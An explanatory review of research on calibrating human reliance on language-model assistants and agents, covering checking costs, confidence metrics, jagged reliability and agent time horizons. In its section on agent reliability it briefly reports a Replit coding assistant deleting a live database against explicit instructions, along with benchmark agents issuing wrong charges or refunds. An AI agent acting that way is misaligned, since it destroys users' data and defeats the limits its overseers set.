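# Calibrating human reliance on language-model assistants and agents with uneven reliability

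## What does it mean to rely on an AI system to the right degree?

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its actual reliability on the task warrants. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, developed the idea for autopilots and industrial controllers. It now applies to anyone who uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. A language model can be an assistant, which answers a person turn by turn, or an agent, which carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on files, accounts or websites. In both cases, someone has to decide which tasks to hand over, which outputs to accept and which to check.

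Suppose an accounts clerk asks an assistant to work out the sales tax on supplier invoices. The assistant gets domestic invoices right 99% of the time and foreign invoices right 80% of the time. The two kinds look alike, the answers read equally smoothly, and the clerk handles the same number of each. After a few weeks, the clerk will have noticed that the assistant is right about nine times in ten. That is close to the true average of 89.5%, but it is too low for domestic invoices and too high for foreign ones. Language models often have this sort of jagged frontier, an irregular boundary between tasks they do well and tasks they do badly, which does not match human ideas of difficulty.

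### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though everyday speech uses "trust" for both. Trust is a person's attitude or expectation that a system will do what is needed, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting an output or handing over a task, whatever the person feels. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) explain that beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on.

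People can also rely on advice from a source they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliance once time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence matter. Questionnaires are therefore a weak substitute for observing what people do. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more willingness to rely on the system followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

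Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, or delegating a task the system will fail. Underreliance means rejecting or redoing an output that is right, or withholding a task the system would do well. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, and give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, which undercut the benefits of installing them.

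Lee and See describe appropriate trust with three properties. The first, calibration, is the match between trust and capability. On a graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. The second, resolution, is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. The clerk who trusts the assistant at 89.5% on everything has no resolution, since the assistant's capability ranges from 80% to 99%.

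The remaining property, specificity, can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a person's trust differs between parts or functions of a system, so the clerk has one expectation for domestic invoices and another for foreign ones. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the system's reliability changes from moment to moment. If a country changes its tax rates in January and the assistant still applies the old ones, the clerk's trust ought to drop in January and recover after an update. This scheme treats trust as a quantity that should match another quantity. Some human-factors researchers reject that view because they see trusting as a continuing process.

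Schoeffer and colleagues use simple arithmetic to show that how often people follow an AI system is a poor measure of whether they rely on it to the right degree. Suppose the AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person follows it on seven. If the person follows the seven right recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and only four of the right ones, four decisions are right. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad would get 5.8 right on average. The agreement rate is 70% in every case, the same as the system's accuracy, which makes the person's reliance look perfectly matched to the system.

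### When checking pays

Whether to check an output depends on what checking costs and what it saves. Let p be the probability that the output is right, L the loss from an error nobody catches, c the cost of a check and d the detection rate, meaning the share of errors that a check catches. A user who accepts the output unchecked loses (1 − p)L on average. A user who checks pays c every time and still loses (1 − d)(1 − p)L through the errors that slip past. Checking is the cheaper course when

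d(1 − p)L > c

Say the clerk needs 5 minutes to check an invoice against the tax tables, an uncaught error costs 100 minutes of corrections at the end of the quarter, and the check catches every error. On a domestic invoice a check saves 0.01 × 100 = 1 minute on average, less than it costs. On a foreign invoice it saves 20. The clerk's possible policies then cost, in minutes per invoice:

| Policy | Domestic | Foreign | Average |
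|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 1 | 20 | 10.5 |
| Check everything | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Check only foreign invoices | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Check half of each, at random | 3 | 12.5 | 7.75 |
| Check only domestic invoices | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |

A clerk who applies the rule to the average, 89.5%, will expect to lose 10.5 minutes on each unchecked invoice and will check everything. That takes 5 minutes per invoice when 3 would be enough, even though the clerk's trust is correct on average. The last three policies all check half the invoices, but the worst uses more than four times as much time as the best, and more than never checking. A manager who only counted checks would see no difference between the three.

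The same rule gives a threshold: checking pays when p is below 1 − c/(dL), which is 95% here. The threshold moves with the stakes. If an error on a domestic invoice cost more than 500 minutes to put right, the clerk should check domestic invoices too. It also moves with the quality of the check. If the clerk's check caught fewer than a quarter of the errors, even foreign invoices would not be worth checking in this way. (The rule leaves out the time it takes to fix an error once caught, and the chance that a check wrongly condemns a good answer. Both make checking less attractive.)

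The detection rate, or the share of errors a check catches, deserves more attention than it usually gets, because rereading a fluent answer is a weak check. Verification means checking an output or action against evidence other than the system's own assurance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it makes verification easier. Their clearest example is a maze. Finding out whether a route exists takes a long search, but if the AI draws the route, a person can trace it in seconds and catch nearly every false "yes". A claim that no route exists is still just as hard to check. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI's verdict on a film review helps much less than drawing the route, because a reader still has to judge the whole review to know whether the verdict is right.

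Even the best policy lets some errors through. The clerk who accepts domestic invoices unchecked will accept one wrong answer in a hundred, and each is an instance of overreliance. Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for judging whether accepting it was a mistake. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the accepted output turns out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person when the person accepted its output. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time using an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is plainly sensible, but an outcome-graded score would still mark it as wrong on the rare occasion when the AI fails.

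They prefer the strategy-graded standard, and the checking rule is a version of it that also accounts for the effort of checking. The standard is harder to apply in practice because it needs probabilities that nobody observes directly, whereas grading by outcome needs only an answer key. That may be why most experiments still grade by outcome.

### Calibrated confidence and discrimination

The clerk's problem would shrink if the assistant attached to each answer a probability of being right. For such figures to help, two separate qualities matter. Confidence is calibrated when stated probabilities match success rates, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its average level. (Calibration here is a property of the system's figures. Lee and See's calibration is a property of the person's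 trust.)

Three hypothetical assistants give identical answers about 100 domestic and 100 foreign invoices. Of these answers, 179 are right and 21 are wrong. The assistants differ only in the confidence they report. The flat assistant reports 89.5% confidence in every answer. The informative assistant reports 99% for domestic invoices and 80% for foreign ones. The timid assistant reports 60% for domestic invoices and 40% for foreign ones.

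Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate across groups of answers sorted by stated confidence, with each group weighted by its size. The timid assistant's confidence is 39 percentage points too low on domestic invoices and 40 too low on foreign ones, so its error is 0.395. The flat assistant and the informative assistant both have an error of zero.

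AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The 179 right and 21 wrong answers form 3,759 pairs. With the informative assistant, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,980 pairs, the two tie in 1,699, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 80, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. The timid assistant ranks the answers in the same order, so it gets the same score.

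The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At a stated probability of 80%, a right answer scores 0.04 and a wrong one scores 0.64, so lower is better. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number.

| Confidence (domestic, foreign) | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
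|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 89.5%, 89.5% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.094 |
| Informative: 99%, 80% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.085 |
| Timid: 60%, 40% | 0.395 | 0.75 | 0.241 |

The timid assistant has easily the worst Brier score of the three, but it can still be more useful than the flat one for deciding what to check. A clerk who takes its confidence figures at face value will check everything, but one who learns from experience that its "60%" answers are nearly always right can check only the "40%" answers and get down to 3 minutes an invoice. A clerk can't learn to do this with the flat assistant, even though it is perfectly calibrated. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a system's confidence will help anyone decide what to check.

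### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments borrow a design from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" takes advice from an "advisor". The participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. The first answer is needed because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, agreement with the AI doesn't show reliance if the participant had already reached the same conclusion. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore reports a switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer when their first answer differed from it, alongside the cruder agreement fraction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, points out that neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good.

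Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriate reliance with two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's advice when they started out wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they started out right and the advice was wrong. In the researchers' experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time by design. When the advice came without explanations, participants kept their correct answer despite wrong advice in 72% of cases, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

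The other ratio makes that reading doubtful. Participants switched only 30% of the time when the advice was right, and 28% of the time when it was wrong, which looks more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to tell good advice from bad. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the figures rose to 39% and 31%, but only the rise from 30% to 39% was statistically significant, and only barely.

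A single combined score for appropriate reliance can improve when people follow more advice that is mostly right, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but there was no detectable difference between the explanations' effect on following right advice and their effect on following wrong advice.

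Some experiments don't record participants' answers before showing them the AI's advice. For these experiments, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who saw the advice with a control group who did not, and uses the control group's disagreement with the AI to estimate how much the advice could have changed people's answers. This works for averages but cannot show how any one person would have answered alone.

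Bids measure reliance in finer steps and are closer to delegation. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for a success. The experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so it was best to bid what the chance was worth. The mean bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

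Bids fell as the tool's observed success rate fell, which is sensible, but they fell only slightly. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of 20 cents. The observed bids dropped by 6 cents. In Lee and See's terms, this looks like poor resolution. The test is not clean, however, because participants wrote their own prompts in the bidding phase and may have doubted their prompts as much as the tool.

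The most careful treatment of what reliance costs comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the two disagree, and then compare the person's actual score with three others:

- The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two, person or AI, is better overall.
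- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks the better bet each time.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of the same ideal decision-maker, forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

Reliance loss is the drop from the benchmark to the constrained benchmark, caused by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the further drop to the person's actual score, caused by following the AI on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that combining person and AI could add.

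Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. Suppose also that the questions contain enough clues for an ideal decision-maker to score 100. The person follows the AI on 70 questions and is right on 45 of them. They are also right on 15 of the other 30, so they score 60, the same as if they had always followed the AI. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 70 times would follow all 60 of its right answers and only 10 wrong ones, and score 90. The person therefore loses 10 points by following the AI too often and 30 by following it on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the AI less would address only the 10-point loss.

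Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law-school admission test. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal, but this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the design could hardly have shown a team beating the AI alone. In a third, on predicting re-arrest, asking participants to answer before they saw the advice brought their level of reliance closer to the ideal but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

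The size of the discrimination loss depends on how good the ideal decision-maker is, which is hard to estimate. When every question is unique, a benchmark computed from the experiment's own data can in effect use the correct answers, which makes human discrimination look worse than it is. Guo and colleagues reran the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. Their method also cannot distinguish people's misjudgments of the AI from their misjudgments of themselves.

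Every measure of appropriate reliance assumes that the right answer is known, and most assume a single decision to accept or reject. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that ordinary use of language models breaks both assumptions. A person may keep the structure of a draft and discard its facts, or adopt the AI's framing over ten turns of conversation without ever accepting a recommendation. For career advice, there may be no right answer to score against. The design that asks for the person's own answer before showing the AI's fits agents even worse, since someone who delegates a day's work has usually not done it already. The evidence is also narrow. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI.

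Ibrahim and colleagues suggest grading outcomes instead of outputs, so that overreliance would mean relying on the model and not getting the result one wanted. That extends measurement to open-ended tasks, but Fok and Weld's objection applies, because a sensible decision to delegate can still end badly. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in a system's output and tracking what people verify, which avoids the problem. In the clerk's case, that would mean recording which invoices the clerk double-checks, and whether the clerk double-checks foreign ones more often.

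## How uneven is the reliability of language models and agents?

The accounts clerk had only two kinds of invoice to tell apart, but people who use language models at work have far more kinds of task, and nothing marks the ones a model does badly. The idea of a jagged frontier comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), which studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group.

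### The consultant experiment

Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. One worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and the third used GPT-4 and also received videos and documents on how to prompt it. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time.

About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for an underserved market. The work had 18 parts, such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had confirmed in advance that GPT-4 could give useful answers to simple prompts on this kind of work. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more parts and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders also scored their answers higher. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average was 4.4 for the group without AI, 5.7 for the group with GPT-4 and 5.9 for the group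 that also had the prompting advice.

The other 373 consultants advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of figures and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion from the same material. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand. With GPT-4 the figure was 70.6%, and with GPT-4 and the prompting advice it was 60%. (With about 120 people in each group, the gap between the last two could be chance.)

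The two groups of consultants who used AI gave more wrong answers, but their answers were rated more coherent, at 6.9 and 7.3 compared with 5.9 for the group without AI. They also finished faster, in 26 to 31 minutes instead of 38. A manager who judged the advice by how well it read would have preferred the less accurate groups.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment shows that GPT-4 could succeed at one typical consulting task and fail at another of similar complexity, and that skilled people working in their own field often missed the difference. They chose the brand task because GPT-4 failed at it, so the experiment cannot show how much consulting work was beyond the model's ability.

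### Where the frontier runs now

A journal published the final version of the study in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026). By then GPT-4 was several generations old, so its failure on the brand question doesn't show what current models can do. They perform much better, but still unevenly.

OpenAI's measurements of its own research work show how uneven the reliability of agents can be. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, the company published a follow-up subtitled *The jagged frontier*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but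 failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The two announcements are consistent, because an agent can complete some tasks that would take a researcher days and still be unable to complete more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on its own.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found another gap in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimization tasks. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

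The likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful outputs, and it works best when a program can check success, as with code and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up in those areas but warns that tasks with harder-to-verify answers may not have seen one. If models are weakest where answers are hard to check, users will also find the models' errors hardest to catch there.

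Models are also uneven within a single kind of work. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik et al., 2026) tested 30 variants of older models on 155 scientific questions, asking for as many distinct, coherent ideas as possible on each. The strongest models varied most, producing dozens of ideas on some questions and very few on others. Part of this variation comes from the scoring, because a count with no upper limit can vary more when its average is high. But the models' strengths also differed by field. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but less well in nanoscience.

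### What it costs not to see the weak spots

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats jaggedness as an information problem. A user needs to know how reliable a model is on the task at hand, but usually sees only its average quality. Gans works out the cost of this in an economic model with three assumptions:

- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer drifts randomly from one task to the next (a Brownian motion), so nearby tasks usually have similar answers.
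- The AI has exact answers at points scattered randomly along the line.
- Between two such points, the AI makes the best possible guess from the answers on either side.

For a task at position x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

(x − a)(b − x)/(b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of the gap. The average error over the gap is one sixth of the gap's length. The user does not see where the known points are, and an answer from the middle of a wide gap can sound as confident as one from near a known point.

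Users also meet the wide gaps more often than a count of gaps would suggest. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans cover 80% of the bridge, so the average span at a random point is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. With λ randomly scattered points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a random task averages 2/λ. The average error is then one sixth of 2/λ, or 1/(3λ).

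Gans sets the value of using the AI on a task at 1 − error/q, compared with 0 for doing without it. Here q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch. A "blind" user, who sees only the average, should adopt the AI when q is at least 1/(3λ). A user who can see the error on each task uses the AI only where the error is below q. Both users' results depend on a single ratio, the tolerance q divided by the average error. Gans's formulas give these values per task, where 1 would be the value of a perfect AI:

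| Tolerance ÷ average error | Blind user | User who sees the error on each task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (does not adopt) | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At a ratio of 0.5, doubling the AI's coverage only brings a user who can't see its weak spots to the break-even point, while being able to see them helps immediately. At a ratio of 4, knowing the weak spots adds almost nothing because the AI is good enough to use everywhere. High stakes lower the ratio, so even a very good model can be near the top of the table for a surgeon or a bank. For these users, finding out where the model is reliable can matter as much as improving its average performance.

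Gans also argues that larger models don't remove jaggedness. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. This result depends on the model's assumption that new knowledge arrives at random. A developer who trained specifically on weak spots would even out the gaps, which Gans treats as a separate kind of improvement. The doubling of users' exposure to wide gaps is measured against a benchmark that counts every gap equally. A benchmark that sampled tasks the way users do would show no such difference.

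Users could learn from experience which tasks a model handles reliably, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways at once. Learning this way also requires the model to produce the same result when it repeats a task.

### Repeating the same task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents do repeat their results. They argue that an average success rate leaves out much of what engineers in aviation and nuclear power mean by reliability, and they measure four properties instead:

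- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, data arrives in a new format or the user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results when it does.

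If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency score on that task is (2p − 1)². The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by this peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

| Success rate on the task | Consistency | Chance that five runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|
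| 0.5 | 0 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 59% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

An agent that always fails also scores 1, since its results never vary. The researchers wanted a measure separate from accuracy, so two agents that are both right 60% of the time can have very different scores. If one always succeeds at 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every task, its consistency is 0.04. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent. The second agent's failures follow no such pattern, so more experience with it would not improve the resolution of the user's trust.

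Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which earlier work had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

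Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, even though accuracy rose substantially. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order.

Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats. Rewording the request caused more trouble, and the effect varied widely between models. The researchers call this counterintuitive, since a failed tool seems like a bigger obstacle than a paraphrase. One success with one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that an agent will handle a user's next request.

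Agents built on recent models, especially Anthropic's, have better-calibrated confidence than earlier ones. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide rare disasters. They cite a case outside the benchmarks in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

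These findings come from two benchmarks, each run with one software setup, and another setup might give different results. The researchers used a language model to judge safety, so the safety results include that model's errors, and they acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective. They also turned off randomness in the models' outputs where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeded by coin toss would score 0.2 on average for consistency instead of 0, because five tosses cannot split evenly and are sometimes lopsided.

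A broader objection is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and that harder tasks keep replacing the ones agents master. But their own formula supports the objection more than their reply suggests. If average accuracy is a, average consistency is at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so a model that nearly always succeeds must also be consistent. However, the minimum applies only to the tasks and wordings included in the average. High accuracy on one phrasing does not guarantee high accuracy on another, and people tend to give a better model harder work.

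### Longer tasks

Harder tasks often take longer, and reliability falls as tasks get longer. METR measures this with the time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains that researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the human time, and find the length at which that chance is 50%.

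In March 2025, the time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These figures have wide margins of error. Early in 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a human would take.

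*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the rate of growth changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

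Few people would hand over a day's work on a 50% chance of success, so the horizons at higher success rates matter more. One way to estimate them is to assume that the chance of failure is the same in every hour of a task. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe a 2025 analysis by Ord which found that METR's data fit this assumption. With a 27-hour horizon, the chance of completing a task of t hours is then

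2^(−t/27)

This corresponds to a failure rate of about 2.5% per hour of human work, whatever time the agent itself takes.

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person more than three days of work would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

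The assumption of a constant failure rate fails when tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 50% success on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. A constant failure rate would have given 80% success at 44 minutes. GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than the assumption predicts, as expected if it failed at some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. If the same ratio held today, a model with 50% success on 27-hour tasks would have 80% success on tasks of about 5 hours, instead of 8.7 hours under a constant failure rate.

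Recovery from errors has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake every 39 hours on average, the rate used for the table, but finds and repairs each one after an average of four hours. On a very long task, the work would be in good order about 39/(39 + 4) = 91% of the time, so the agent's chance of success would level off there and it would have no 50% horizon. Repeated attempts also help if success can be tested reliably. Two independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate give a 75% chance that at least one works.

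Some mistakes make later ones more likely, which violates the assumption more seriously. Margondai and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a long business simulation from 2025 in which every model tested had some runs that fell into failure loops and never recovered.

Benchmarks may also overstate how well agents perform in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates of time horizons at 80% success with data from inside AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the selection of clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade, whereas real work is messier. The size of the gap is uncertain because the METR-based estimates are extrapolated from general capability scores, and because some real requests may be impossible for anyone to complete. Even so,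 a 33-fold gap could shrink a lot and still be large, so users should not expect a benchmark horizon to hold in their own work.

### A frontier that moves

Users' knowledge of models' weak spots also goes out of date. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by putting models in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

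Careful reviews can go out of date just as fast. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues listed performance on the preceding test, ARC-AGI-2, among the more durable human advantages, citing model scores under 5% at the test's release in 2025. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it.

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the chance of failure per hour is constant, one doubling raises success on a task at the old horizon from 50% to 71%, and a year of doublings raises it to 93%. A user who stopped delegating a task after several failures and never tried again would soon rely on the model too little. The gains will differ between tasks, so a user cannot raise their trust by the same amount for all of them. For example, a new version may be much better at a long coding job but no better at judging whether the job was worth doing.

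### The same model for different users

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6.2 Astra differ by 30 points because of the setup alone. Zhao (2026) argues more generally in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that reliability depends on the user as well as the model. The idea comes from software engineering, where reliability means the probability of working without failure under stated conditions of use. Those conditions include an operational profile, which lists the tasks a user brings and how often each comes up. In a simple case, a user's failure rate is the average of the failure rates on each kind of task, weighted by how often the user brings that kind.

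The clerk's assistant, which is right on 99% of domestic invoices and 80% of foreign ones, would fail at different rates in different firms. It would fail on about 2% of invoices at a firm where 95% are domestic, and on about 16% at a firm where 80% are foreign. A published accuracy of 89.5%, the average of the two rates, would be too low for the first firm and too high for the second.

Zhao illustrates the point with a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the recorded faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A benchmark of difficult tasks helps developers find weaknesses, but like a count of faults, it doesn't show how often a given user will run into them.

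Users also differ in what they count as a failure. One may accept a blunt email that another would have to rewrite. They also word their requests differently, and Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that wording alone can change whether an agent succeeds.

Zhao's paper sets out a research programme but does not test a complete method on real users. A personal reliability estimate is difficult to get in practice because it needs so much evidence. To be 95% confident that the assistant now fails on fewer than 1% of foreign invoices, the clerk would need to see it handle 299 in a row without an error, assuming failures are independent. At ten a day, checking them would take six weeks, and the clerk might have to start again if the model changed during that time.

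## Can people predict where a model will succeed?

People usually see only a few of an assistant's answers before relying on it, and they guess from those how it will do on everything else. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the pattern behind these guesses the human generalization function. It takes a model's answer to one question and gives a person's estimate of the chance that the model will answer another correctly.

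### Generalizing from one answer

Vafa and colleagues measured this function with an online survey. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get it right. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. The tasks ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

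For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for instance, tells people little about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those in the survey. BERT's success also showed that people generalize in consistent ways, since it predicted revisions on new pairs with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. Its predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%).

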